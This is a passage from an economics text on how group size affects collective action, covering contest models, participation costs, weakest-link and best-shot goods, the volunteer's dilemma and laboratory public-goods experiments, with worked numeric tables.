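| *x*²/2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 19.5 | 5.0 |
| *x*³/3 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

With linear cost, the small group wins four times in five, as Olson would have expected. The two groups are equally likely to win when cost is quadratic, and the large group is more likely to win when cost is cubic.

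To match the small group's total, each member of the large group needs to do only a quarter as much, but she also has only a quarter as much to gain. With linear cost, her marginal cost is the same however little she does, so the weaker incentive leads the large group to provide less. When marginal cost rises with effort, dividing the work among more people lowers it for each of them. With quadratic cost, her marginal cost at a quarter of the effort is a quarter as high, which exactly offsets the smaller reward. With cubic cost, it is a sixteenth as high, so she does more than a quarter as much.

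The rising cost has to be each contributor's cost of her own effort. In the earlier example of the property owners, lobbying for a rebate at level *T* cost *T*² dollars, which also rises steeply. But that cost depended on the level the group reached, not on how many people paid, so having more owners did not make it cheaper to raise the level further.

### How much publicness it takes

Esteban and Ray proved that if *ε* is always above 1, a larger group wins more often whatever the value of *λ*. If *ε* is lower, the result depends on how much of the prize's value to a member comes from the nonrival part. Call this fraction *θ*:

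*θ* = *λP* / (*λP* + (1 − *λ*)*M*/*n*).

The larger of two groups is sure to have the better chance of winning if *θ*, calculated for the smaller group, is at least 1 − *ε*. The closer *ε* is to 1, the less public the prize needs to be. If *ε* is constant, Olson's prediction holds at every group size in only two cases. Either costs are linear and members divide at least part of the prize, or members divide all of it and *ε* is below 1.

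The fraction *θ* rises with group size, because each member's share of the divided part shrinks while the value of the nonrival part stays the same. Suppose that the nonrival part is worth 10 to each member, that the rest is a fund of 400 split equally among the members, and that *ε* is 0.5. Then *θ* is 0.2 in a group of 10, 0.5 in a group of 40 and 0.8 in a group of 160. If these three groups compete, the stopping rule gives the groups of 10 and 160 a 36% chance each of winning and the group of 40 only 28%. Members of the middle group get much less from the fund than members of the smallest group, and there are not enough of them to make up for it. So even for one prize and one cost curve, larger groups may not consistently do better or worse.

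These comparisons are between groups in the same contest. The result could differ when one group grows and the others stay the same size, since the others will react. Esteban and Ray found that the same condition is sufficient for the growing group's chance of winning to rise. When the condition holds, the growing group would have a better chance at the old level of total effort, and all the groups' chances would add up to more than 1. Total effort therefore has to rise until they add up to 1 again. This lowers every other group's chance, so the growing group's chance must be higher than before.

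The condition on costs is also related to Chamberlin's classification of goods, in which a good is normal if a member cuts back by less than others add. In this model, that happens exactly when *ε* is above zero.

### Winning more often and gaining less

In the last two columns of the table, a member of the large group does worse in every row. Even with cubic cost, where her group wins 61% of the time, her expected net gain is 6.1, compared with 15.1 for a member of the small group. Esteban and Ray proved that this always holds for a completely divided prize of a given size. Members of a larger group each put in less effort, but the saving never makes up for their smaller share of the prize.

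For a fully nonrival prize, the ranking reverses. If winning were worth 40 to every member of both groups and cost were quadratic, the group of 40 would win two times in three. Each of its members would work half as hard as a member of the small group and expect a net gain of 26.6, compared with 12.9 for a member of the small group. For mixed prizes, the outcome depends on the details. But if the prize is at least partly nonrival, further growth benefits a group's members once the group is large enough.

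A group that can choose its own size may therefore stay small when its members would have to divide the prize, even if growing would improve its chance of winning. In *Groups in conflict*, Mayoral and Ray (2022) looked for this pattern in a global dataset of ethnic groups. Their theory predicts that groups fighting over private prizes, such as oil, tend to be small, while those fighting over public prizes, such as civil and political rights, tend to be large. They found significant support for both predictions. This is evidence that rivalness affects which groups fight, but it is not evidence about which groups win.

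Esteban and Ray also appealed to the maxim "divide and conquer". They argued that if smaller groups were more effective, a ruler who split his opponents would only strengthen them. Their model supports the maxim less well than they suggest. Suppose a ruling party of 40 faces an opposition of 40 over a completely divided prize, with quadratic cost, so that each wins half the time. If the opposition splits into four parties of 10 that each want the prize for themselves, the ruling party's chance of winning falls to 20%, the same as each fragment's. With cubic cost, it falls to about 31%. In both cases, each fragment wins less often than the united opposition did, but the four together win more often.

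### Paying members for their effort

Equal division gives a member no extra reward for working harder. A group could instead divide some of the prize in proportion to effort, which would make the prize itself one of Olson's selective incentives. Nitzan and Ueda (2010), in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, let each group's leader decide how much of the divisible part to distribute this way, to make the members as well off as possible. They proved that a larger group then always has the better chance of winning, unless the prize is purely private and costs don't rise steeply enough.

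The contest between 10 and 40 members shows how this works. The prize is again 400 and completely divided, and cost is quadratic. Nitzan and Ueda's formulas give:

| | Group of 10 | Group of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the prize paid according to effort | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Effort of each member | 2.98 | 1.49 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Net gain of each member | 8.9 | 5.6 |

Under equal division the two groups had even chances. The large group now wins twice as often as the small one, because rewards for effort have removed most of the free riding that held it back. The small group rewards effort more heavily than the large one does. Such rewards make members compete with one another for shares and can drive them to work harder than is good for the group, so a group with a good chance of winning can reward effort less. Nitzan and Ueda therefore interpret strong incentives as a sign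 of a group's disadvantage.

The rewards leave the fifty people worse off in total. Under equal division, they put in effort worth about 6 altogether to compete for a prize of 400. With rewards, they put in about 89, and the prize is no larger. When groups compete for a fixed prize, a group that overcomes free riding gains partly at its rival's expense.

Nitzan and Ueda assumed that no group can see how its rivals share the prize. *Strategic choice of sharing rules in collective contests* reaches a less uniform conclusion for two groups that use their sharing rules strategically. For most mixtures of public and private prize, the large group chooses a rule that drives the small one out of the contest. But when the prize is private enough, the small group wins more often, as Olson would have predicted. The results probably differ because a rule can deter only a rival that sees it.

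Both models require someone to measure each member's effort and withhold part of the prize from those who did little. A firm can do this through bonuses, but a movement for voting rights cannot give its hardest workers a larger vote. Nitzan and Ueda also conceded that free riding may keep a large group from organising at all, so their result applies to groups that have already solved much of Olson's problem.

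### The price of the first hour

Esteban and Ray give two main reasons why costs rise. A day has only 24 hours, so each further hour given to a cause takes time from something more valuable. Lenders are also unlikely to finance lobbying without limit, and someone who has to use her own money gives up more important purchases as she gives more. The cost of giving money would be constant only if people could borrow any amount at a fixed rate of interest. Both reasons apply more strongly to poor people, who find it harder to borrow and more often contribute time. Esteban and Ray therefore expected large groups to campaign over welfare or job training, and narrow groups of rich people to campaign over taxes and tariffs.

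Their argument is convincing for people who give a lot, such as full-time organisers. It is weaker for people who give very little, perhaps ten minutes each, as members of large groups usually do. The model assumes that marginal cost starts at zero, so a member can always lower the marginal cost of her contribution by making it smaller. If marginal cost is 1 + *x* instead of *x*, even the first unit of effort is costly. The elasticity of marginal cost is then 0.5 at an effort of 1, but less than 0.05 at an effort of 0.05, where cost is practically linear. In the contest between 10 and 40 members for a completely divided prize, this change raises the small group's chance of winning from 50% to 73%.

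### A small fixed cost of taking part

People often have to find out about a campaign, travel to a meeting or fill in a form before they can contribute. This cost is fixed, because it is the same however much they then give. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, first moved Esteban and Ray's rising costs from the contest into an ordinary model of a public good, and found that the results still held. They then added a small fixed cost of participation, and found that large groups failed to provide the good if it was sufficiently rival, as Olson had claimed.

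A fixed cost takes away the large group's advantage because that advantage comes from spreading the effort thinly. Let effort again have a quadratic cost, and let each participant pay 0.05 on top. Supplying 10 units of effort then costs, per unit:

| People sharing the work | Effort of each | Cost per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

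Adding people lowers the group's total cost until it has about 32 members, because each person does less of the work. Beyond that size, the added cost of getting more people to the meeting exceeds the savings from sharing the work.

A fixed cost also gives individual members less reason to take part. When the group of 40 competed with the group of 10 under quadratic cost and equal division, a member of the large group who stayed at home would have lowered her side's chance of winning from 50% to 49.4%. Her effort was worth 0.06 to her and cost 0.03, so she gained 0.03 by taking part. A fixed cost of 0.05 would more than cancel that gain. A member of the small group gained 0.55 by taking part, so the same fixed cost would still leave her 0.50 ahead.

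When some members of the large group drop out, each remaining member's effort counts for more, so participation doesn't collapse at once. In one equilibrium, 25 of the 40 members take part, and the group's chance of winning is 44% instead of 50%. But if the group grows while the prize stays at 400, each member's share shrinks. With more than 8,000 members, a share is worth less than 0.05, and nobody would bear the fixed cost even if her taking part were certain to win the prize.

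If the good is nonrival, growth in the group does not weaken a lone contributor's reason to pay the fixed cost, as with the $15 petition fee in the rebate example. The fixed cost then limits how many people contribute but does not stop contributions altogether. The same is true of a mixed prize whose nonrival part is worth a good deal more to each member than the fixed cost. The choice between *λ* and *b* matters here because Pecorino and Temimi described rivalness by a crowding exponent, which does not guarantee each member such a minimum benefit.

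### Money, hours and clicks

A fixed cost matters more the larger it is relative to what one person gains by taking part. For a firm with a million dollars at stake in a tax bill, the cost of joining the trade association's campaign is trivial. The firm also contributes mostly money, and the marginal cost of giving money hardly rises for a firm with good credit. So neither Esteban and Ray's argument nor the reply to it makes much difference here, and the main question is still how rival the benefit is, as it was for Chamberlin.

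The two arguments conflict when applied to volunteers' time. Each extra hour is harder for a person to give, which favours a large group, but an evening meeting also requires childcare and an hour of travel. A residents' association that needs 200 hours of work can reasonably ask 50 people for four hours each, but not 12,000 people for one minute each, because hardly anyone would leave home for a minute's work.

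Signing an online petition requires no travel. *Which Public Goods Are Endangered?*, a study of how new communication technologies affect Olson's thesis, found that these technologies eliminate many of the organisational advantages he had attributed to small groups, though they help some kinds of collective action and hurt others. If signing takes ten seconds, it still costs 5 cents to someone who values her time at $18 an hour. If the petition asks for a nonrival reform worth $1,000 to her, self-interest is reason enough to sign if her signature raises the odds of success by 1 in 20,000. If it asks for a million dollars that 100,000 people will divide, her share is $10, and her signature would have to raise the odds by 1 in 200. One signature among thousands might conceivably raise the odds by 1 in 20,000, but almost certainly not by 1 in 200.

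Organising can reduce the effect of participation costs. Battaglini and Palfrey (2023), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, compared unorganised groups with organisations whose members report honestly on their own situation and are willing to follow instructions. As group size grew without limit, the best such organisation's chance of success approached the same value as an unorganised group's. But where that value was zero, the organisation's chance fell much more slowly, so even very large organisations could still have a substantial chance.

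Timing also matters, because people may put off joining until they see whether others commit. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models a group whose members decide over time whether to join an action that needs a minimum number of participants. Each member knows only her own cost of joining. In this model, large groups succeed immediately or not at all.

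## How individual contributions combine

The models so far add up members' contributions, so a unit from one member adds as much as a unit from any other. Many goods combine contributions differently. The aggregation rule specifies how individual contributions determine the amount of the good. Under some rules, a larger group does worse even when the good is fully nonrival.

| Aggregation rule | What the group gets | Example |
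|---|---|---|
| Sum | all contributions added together | cleaner air over a city |
| Weakest link | the smallest contribution | a dyke around an island |
| Best shot | the largest contribution | a vaccine |
| Threshold | nothing until enough members contribute | a village fair that takes six people to run |

Olson, Chamberlin and McGuire all assumed that the amount of a collective good is the sum of members' contributions. This assumption fits the air over a city, where emitting a kilogram less soot has the same effect whoever does it. Members cut back when others give because one member's contribution can replace another's.

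### A dyke is as high as its lowest stretch

Suppose ten families share a low island and each builds the dyke along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the lowest stretch of dyke determines how well everyone is protected. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote this rule as the minimum of the individual contributions.

If each family has an income of 10 and the tastes of the running example, a family living alone would spend 5 on its dyke. When the neighbours have all spent 5, a family that spends less exposes itself to the sea along with everyone else, so it cannot free ride and spends 5 too. That is also the best amount for the group, because raising the whole dyke further would cost each family more than the extra protection is worth to it. The shortfall is therefore zero, however many families there are.

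However, the families may not build that high. If one neighbour stops at 2, nobody else has a reason to go higher, so every common height from 0 to 5 is a Nash equilibrium. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, Barbieri and Malueg let each participant know only their own cost of contributing. They found several equilibria even among participants who were alike at the outset, and the best equilibrium was still inefficient.

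A larger group is also more likely to include someone who fails to contribute. If each family has a 1% chance of neglecting its stretch, the dyke holds 90% of the time with ten families but only 37% of the time with a hundred. The same would be true of AI developers if the least careful one determined the level of risk for everyone.

Neighbours can pay for a stretch whose owner has no money, but because their gifts to it add up, each can free ride on the others. In the running example, if one of the ten families is penniless and the other nine each decide alone how much to give, the dyke reaches a height of 3.2, when 4.5 would be best. On an island ten times as large, with ten penniless families among a hundred, the best height is still 4.5, but a donor who wants one more unit of protection has to raise ten stretches besides her own, and the dyke reaches only 0.8. Quarantines pose this problem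 in practice. A contagious disease escapes through the country with the weakest quarantine, and if many countries are too poor to run one, each rich country would prefer that another rich country help the poor ones.

### One good vaccine is enough

Once one laboratory has a vaccine that works, a worse one from another laboratory adds little. The discovery is nonrival even though doses are rival, and the number of countries that need the vaccine does not affect whether a laboratory can discover it.

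If members differ in ability, a larger group is more likely to get the good. Suppose each country has a 2% chance of having a laboratory that can find the vaccine and is willing to pay for the search. By the same calculation that Oliver and Marwell used for the network fee, the chance that at least one country has such a laboratory is 18% among ten countries and 87% among a hundred. A region may therefore find it harder to get such a good than the whole world would.

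In the running example, if all members are equally able to succeed, one spends 5 and the rest spend nothing, because a smaller second contribution would be useless and a larger one would cost too much. The group would do far better if its members pooled their money behind a single contributor. The next table shows how much of the good identical members provide, with the best amount in brackets. The weakest-link figures assume that members reach the best equilibrium.

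| Members | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (5) | 5 (5) | 5 (5) |
| 10 | 9.1 (50) | 5 (5) | 5 (50) |
| 100 | 9.9 (500) | 5 (5) | 5 (500) |

On this reasoning, people should free ride least when the smallest contribution determines how much of the good is provided (weakest link) and most when the largest does (best shot). Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

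The best-shot column is based on the assumption that somebody contributes. But the contributor ends up with 5 units of private goods and everyone else with 10, so each member would prefer that someone else contribute.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) studies the simplest form of this problem, in which the threshold is one contribution. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. One call to the authorities is enough. Any driver would call if she knew that nobody else would, but her effort is wasted if somebody else calls.

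Suppose the repair is worth *v* to each of *n* drivers, and a driver who calls loses *c*, which is less than *v*. As with the neighbours and the snow, there are *n* equilibria in which exactly one driver calls, and the drivers have no way to know which of them should call. If they are all in the same position and cannot talk, it is natural to look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone calls with the same probability.

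Let *q* be the probability that any one driver does not call. A driver who calls gets *v* − *c* for certain. One who does not call gets *v* unless all the other *n* − 1 drivers also fail to call, which happens with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). She is willing to leave her choice to chance only if the two options are equally good:

*v* − *c* = *v* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)).

This gives *q* = (*c*/*v*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). The chance that nobody calls is *q*^*n*, or

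(*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If a call costs a quarter of what the repair is worth, the results are:

| Drivers | Chance that each one calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 24.7% |

The chance that nobody calls rises toward 25% as the group grows. Olson's claim that a large group is less likely to get even a minimal amount therefore holds here, for a good that is fully nonrival and costs the same at every group size. The network fee gave the opposite result because everyone willing to pay did so, whatever the others did. If ten drivers each called with the 75% probability of a driver in a pair, the chance of no call would be about one in a million. But each driver relies on the other nine and so is less likely to call, which outweighs the effect of having more drivers.

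Members of a larger group are no worse off, however. Since calling and not calling are equally good, everyone's expected gain is *v* − *c*, the same as for a driver alone on the road. But a group of a hundred forgoes the saving it could make by having just one member call.

One important assumption is that calling costs everyone the same. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, let costs differ and assume each member knows only her own. The chance of provision can then rise or fall with group size, but the average member is always better off in a larger group. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, argue that unequal groups can solve the problem because it's more obvious who should act.

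The other assumption is that everybody would prefer someone else to volunteer. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments generally find that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically not that the good is less likely to be provided. An experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues offers one explanation. They gave $10 to all but one member of a group, and let anyone who had received the money give up $1 or $4 to help the one left out. Only the first person to volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% of people, depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had paid, volunteered at the first possible moment even when others could have done so. If 15% of people do this, a random group of thirty has less than a 1% chance of containing none of them. But the share was lower when helping cost more, so it may be very small for a task that is dangerous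 or takes months.

### When it takes six

A few eager contributors are not enough if the good needs many. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies goods that need more than one contributor. Members decide at the same time whether to contribute at a fixed cost, which is not refunded if too few others contribute.

Suppose that a village fair takes six helpers, is worth 100 to each member and costs each helper 20. Helping makes a difference only if exactly five others help. With fewer, the fair fails anyway, and with more, it takes place anyway. A member is therefore willing to leave the choice to chance only if

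chance that exactly five others help = 20/100.

For most group sizes, either two probabilities of helping satisfy this condition or none does. It is also always an equilibrium that nobody helps, because one helper alone achieves nothing. Nöldeke and Peña concentrated on the symmetric equilibrium that is best for the members, the one with the highest probability of helping. They proved that the chance of provision and each member's expected gain both fall as the group grows. They used the same threshold and relative cost as an illustration, and their condition gives these figures:

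| Members | Chance that each one helps | Chance that the fair takes place | Expected gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96% | 97% | 78 |
| 12 | 54% | 72% | 61 |
| 22 | 25% | 47% | 42 |
| 23 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Adding the 23rd member ends the fair. One person's help makes a difference only if exactly five of the other 22 help, and the chance of that is at most 19.9%, however likely each of them is to help. The expected gain from helping is therefore always less than the cost, which is a fifth of the benefit. If the cost were below about 17.5% of the benefit, the chance of a fair would still fall as the group grew, but it would level off above zero.

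This supports Olson more strongly than the volunteer's dilemma does, because members of the larger group are now worse off as well. The result depends on which equilibrium the group reaches. In the other equilibrium where people sometimes help, expected gains rise with group size, but Nöldeke and Peña set it aside because it is unstable, meaning that small changes in behaviour would lead people away from it. Refunding the helpers' costs when the fair fails would not reverse the result, at least when those costs are low enough.

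The threshold in the example stays at six as the village grows. In other cases it grows too, since a protest may need more people in a large country than in a small one. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey assume that members differ in how much they give up by acting and that some give up almost nothing, so a larger group has more members who will act for very little. They found that an unorganised group of *n* members becomes almost certain to succeed as it grows if the threshold grows more slowly than *n*^(2/3), and almost certain to fail if the threshold grows faster. When a group grows from a thousand to a million members, *n*^(2/3) rises only from 100 to 10,000. The threshold for a movement that always needs 5% of its members would rise from 50 to 50,000, so the movement would almost certainly fail once it was large enough.

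### Drawing lots and sharing the bill

The fair fails because nobody knows who else will help, not because it costs too much. If the 22 villagers draw lots for the six places, each person drawn knows that the fair will fail without her. She would rather pay 20 than lose the fair, so it always takes place. With this much coordination, the larger group does better. The expected gain per member is 95 in a village of 22 and 83 in a village of seven, because each person in the larger village is less likely to be drawn.

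A lottery works less well if contributing is a greater burden for some people than for others. Battaglini and Palfrey describe an event that needs three of ten people for an afternoon and is worth 0.5 to each. Someone whose afternoon is worth more than 0.5 to her will refuse if she is drawn. They therefore propose first asking who is willing, calling the event off if fewer than three are, and otherwise drawing three names from the willing.

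Konrad (2025), in *Multiple teams and the volunteer's dilemma*, divided the possible volunteers into small teams that can coordinate internally but not with other teams. If coordination costs nothing, the combined payoff depends only on the number of teams, not on how many people they contain.

Sharing the cost can also change the result. Suppose that five people can each supply one unit of a good at a cost of 5. Once the group has at least three units, each unit is worth 4 to every member. A person who had to pay for his own unit would not add a fourth, since he would spend 5 to get 4. But if all five split the cost of every unit equally, whoever supplies it, one more unit costs him only 1. His payoff then depends on how many of the others contribute:

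| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He does not | 0 | −1 | −2 | 9 | 12 |
| He does | −1 | −2 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Each of the five members gains by contributing if he expects at least two others to contribute, but not otherwise. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if he can be sure that enough others will. It has two equilibria in which everyone makes a definite choice. In one, nobody contributes. In the other, all five contribute and get 15 each, which is the best outcome for the group. If a hundred people split the cost instead of five, a wasted unit costs each of them 0.05 instead of 1, so contributing becomes less risky as the group grows.

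Much of the effect here depends on sharing the cost, which must also be charged to people who contribute nothing. The United Nations can finance peacekeeping this way because it charges each member country a share. If a group cannot collect from its members, sharing the cost only moves the free rider problem from supplying the good to paying for it.

Some costs fall as more people act, even if nobody collects contributions. For example, employees who report wrongdoing together are harder to punish than one who does so alone. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a cost per volunteer that falls exponentially with the number of volunteers. Suppose acting costs a lone volunteer a quarter of the benefit, two volunteers a sixteenth each, and three a sixty-fourth each. The chance that nobody acts then stays below 1% at every group size and is lower in a group of a hundred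 than in a pair. If the cost to a lone volunteer is high, however, provision still becomes less likely as the group grows.

People who face the same problem repeatedly can also respond to what happened last time. In *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, Wang and Zudenkova (2014) consider groups such as a circle of programmers in which only some members know how to fix a bug at any given time. Those who can fix it do so because they will need the others later, and if a bug goes unfixed, everyone stops helping for a while as punishment. Wang and Zudenkova found that growth strengthens cooperation in small groups, since a programmer alone has nobody to rely on. Growth weakens cooperation in large groups, since in a very large circle someone else will almost certainly fix the bug, and a member who shirks is unlikely to set off the punishment.

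## Experiments and field studies of group size

Gerald Marwell began testing people's willingness to contribute years before he and Oliver published their paper on group size. In experiments he published with Ames from 1979 on, people gave substantial amounts to a common fund, although each would have earned more by giving nothing. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, report that later researchers reproduced this result under some conditions but found far more free riding under others. Isaac, Walker and Williams then varied group size, among other conditions.

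### Tokens in two accounts

In each round of the standard experiment, everyone receives some tokens and divides them between a private account and a common one. In Isaac and colleagues' version, each person has 50 tokens, and a token in the private account earns its owner 1 cent. A token in the common account pays every member the same amount, whoever put it there. The marginal per capita return is that amount divided by what the token would have earned in the private account. If the return is 0.30 and the group has four members, a person who contributes a token gives up 1 cent and gets 0.3 cents back, while the four together receive 1.2 cents.

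Experimenters keep the return below 1, so that giving costs the giver money, and above 1/*n*, so that the group gains from it. In a single round, a person then earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Repeating the game doesn't change the prediction if everyone knows when it will end. Nobody has a reason to give in the last round, so nobody can hope to influence that round by giving in the one before, and so on back to the first. The group earns most if everyone gives every token, so the percentage of tokens given measures how close giving comes to the best amount for the group.

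Olson's argument joined two changes that often occur together as a group grows. There are more members, and each gets a smaller share of the benefit. An experimenter can separate them by choosing the return. Suppose a group of four with a return of 0.75 grows to ten:

| | Members | Marginal per capita return | What one token earns the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 4 | 0.75 | 3 cents |
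| After growth, nonrival good | 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 cents |
| After growth, fully rival good | 10 | 0.30 | 3 cents |

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, tested groups of 4 and 10 at both a high and a low return per member. Larger groups contributed less when the return fell with size, as it does when members crowd one another. When the return stayed the same, larger size did no harm, and the groups of 10 contributed, if anything, more than the groups of 4.

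Isaac and colleagues describe that last difference as a tendency without statistical support, but Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, read the same data as showing a significant increase at a return of 0.30 and none at 0.75. Under both readings, adding people did not by itself reduce contributions.

### Groups of forty and a hundred

Critics could still object that ten people are too few to behave like one of Olson's large groups. But paying a hundred people in cash was expensive, and no laboratory had enough seats. Isaac and colleagues avoided both problems by recruiting economics students to take part over a computer network for course credit. The students logged on when they chose, made one decision, and came back days later for the next round. They earned up to 3 points towards their course grade, depending on how their earnings compared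 with the most and the least that anyone in the same position could have earned, so being in a larger group did not in itself earn anyone a better grade.

The study consisted of 87 experiments with 1,908 participants. At a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. The return affected how much people gave in the small groups, but people in the large groups gave about as much at 0.30 as at 0.75.

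When a student missed a round, the computer put all of his tokens into the private account, which made the large groups look less generous than they were. In the groups of 100, between 35% and 45% of students missed each of the later rounds, while average giving was between 30% and 40%. If 40% were absent and the average was 35%, those who took part gave about 58% of their tokens. Absence was even more common in groups of four with the low return, where it reached 60%. Some of the difference between small and large groups may therefore come from students losing interest rather than deciding to free ride.

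Three experiments that paid people in cash make it unlikely that absence explains the whole difference. Each cost more than $900 and had 40 people play at the same time, at two universities linked by computer, so nobody could miss a round. People gave even more than in the corresponding groups that played for grades.

Isaac and colleagues then tested whether people gave because they misunderstood the payoffs or because they needed more rounds to learn that giving nothing pays best. A handout showing which choices would earn an individual and the group the most and the least did not significantly change giving in groups of ten. In experiments with 40 rounds, experienced players started by giving 57.5% and ended at 6.8%. In one with 60 rounds, players with still more experience started at 51% and were still giving 19.2% at the end. Giving fell more slowly in longer games, so the number of rounds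 left seems to have mattered more than the number already played.

This pattern suggested a third explanation, that people give in order to encourage others to give. It departs from Cournot behaviour, in which nobody expects a response. Write *r* for the marginal per capita return. A person who gives one token loses 1 − *r*, and she recovers the loss if each of the other members gives, on average,

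(1 − *r*) / (*r* × (*n* − 1))

tokens in return. The experiments had these break-even points:

| Members | *r* = 0.75 | *r* = 0.30 | *r* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.78 | |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.26 | |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.02 | |

With a return of 0.30, someone who gives in order to encourage others breaks even in a group of four only if each of the others matches most of what she gives. In a group of a hundred, she breaks even if each of the others gives about a fiftieth of a token for every token of hers. This break-even point varies a lot with group size at a return of 0.30 but hardly at all at 0.75, which fits the finding that size affected giving only at 0.30. Isaac and colleagues also predicted that 40 people with a return of 0.03 would give much less than 40 people with 0.30, and they did. But the explanation is incomplete, because many people still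 gave in the final round, when there was nobody left to encourage. Isaac and colleagues suggested that these people may have been motivated by a sense of fairness or pleasure in giving.

Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, repeated the comparison over the internet with 1,110 members of the general public, again with a return of 0.30. Groups of 40 were 6% more efficient than groups of 10, and groups of 100 were 10% more efficient. The proportion who gave nothing was the same at every size, although participants continued to believe that larger groups had more free riders. Contributors gave more in the larger groups, and their giving declined more slowly.

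According to Weimann and colleagues, Nosenzo and others (2015) found that, in small groups with a return of 0.75, adding members lowered contributions in the later rounds.

### Very small returns

A return of 0.30 is high for a group of 100, since a dollar given to the common account would be worth $30 to the group. Olson had in mind people who gain almost nothing from their own contributions. Weimann and colleagues tested that case by linking laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play for cash at once. Each participant had €1.20 in each of ten rounds. At a return of 0.04, someone who gave it all in a round got back less than 5 cents from that contribution.

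At a return of 0.04, each €1 given pays 4 cents to every member of the group. No experiment can compare a group of four with a group of a hundred at this return, because it presents a dilemma only when many people benefit. In a group of four, the €1 would be worth only 16 cents to everyone together, so the group would do better if nobody gave.

The authors therefore used as their benchmark eight people with a return of 0.25. These groups gave 26.9% on average, and groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 gave 22.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only eight groups of each kind, too few to show that the two are equal. Later treatments filled in the sizes between. The table gives the average percentage given over all ten rounds, from a working paper version, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*:

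| Members | Return 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | | | | 26.9 |
| 20 | | | 12.0 | | |
| 30 | | 10.3 | 19.5 | 25.6 | |
| 40 | | 15.5 | 19.0 | 30.6 | |
| 60 | 11.1 | 20.2 | 26.0 | | |
| 100 | 13.4 | 22.8 | | | |

The return is fixed within each column, as it would be for a nonrival good. The percentage rises as the group grows, with one slight exception. At a return of 0.04, it more than doubles between groups of 30 and groups of 100.

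The same figures can also show what happens when a good is fully rival, although the authors did not arrange them for this purpose. If members divide whatever a contribution yields, the return multiplied by the number of members stays constant. Several treatments happen to match in this way:

| What €1 given is worth to the whole group | Members | Percentage given |
|---|---|---|
| €1.20 | 20, 30, 60 | 12.0, 10.3, 11.1 |
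| €2.00 | 8, 100 | 26.9, 13.4 |
| €2.40 | 40, 60 | 19.0, 20.2 |
| €3.60 | 30, 60 | 25.6, 26.0 |

Between 20 and 60 members, crowding made almost no difference to the percentage given. Each member of the group of 60 therefore got nearly as much from the common account as each member of the group of 20, even though three times as many people shared it. Between 8 and 100 members, the percentage fell by half. Isaac and colleagues' results are similar. Ten people with a return of 0.30 gave less than four people with 0.75, but a hundred people with 0.30 gave about as much as forty with 0.75. The damage from crowding that Isaac and Walker found seems to occur mostly when a small group grows, not when a large group grows further.

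One possible explanation is the proportion of the group that must give before each giver gets their money back. At a return of 0.04, 25 people must give whatever the size of the group, which is 83% of a group of 30 but only 25% of a group of 100. This number is almost the same as Hardin's *k*, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain from providing the good by itself. If the good is fully rival, the number needed grows with the group and the proportion stays the same. The economists Davis and Holt had suggested that people cooperate more when the necessary proportion is smaller, and most of the matched treatments fit this.

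Weimann and colleagues preferred a different measure, the distance between the actual return and 1/*n*, the return above which the group gains from giving. They argued that people give when they can easily see that everyone would benefit if all gave, and that a greater distance makes this easier to see. The return was 0.01 above 1/*n* both in groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and in groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, and these groups gave similar amounts (12.0% and 13.4%). In most of their statistical tests, this measure fitted the data better than Davis and Holt's. However, neither measure is direct evidence of what participants were thinking, and a person who cares about other people's earnings would also give more when each euro she gives earns the group more.

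The paper concluded that Olson was wrong to expect large groups with tiny returns to provide nothing. Its evidence is stronger for the early rounds than for the late ones. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 gave 32.1% in the first round but only 3.7% in the tenth. In Isaac and colleagues' single cash experiment with 40 people and a return of 0.03, giving fell to zero by the end. Giving also declines in small groups, though the eight people with a return of 0.25 still gave 12.6% in the last round.

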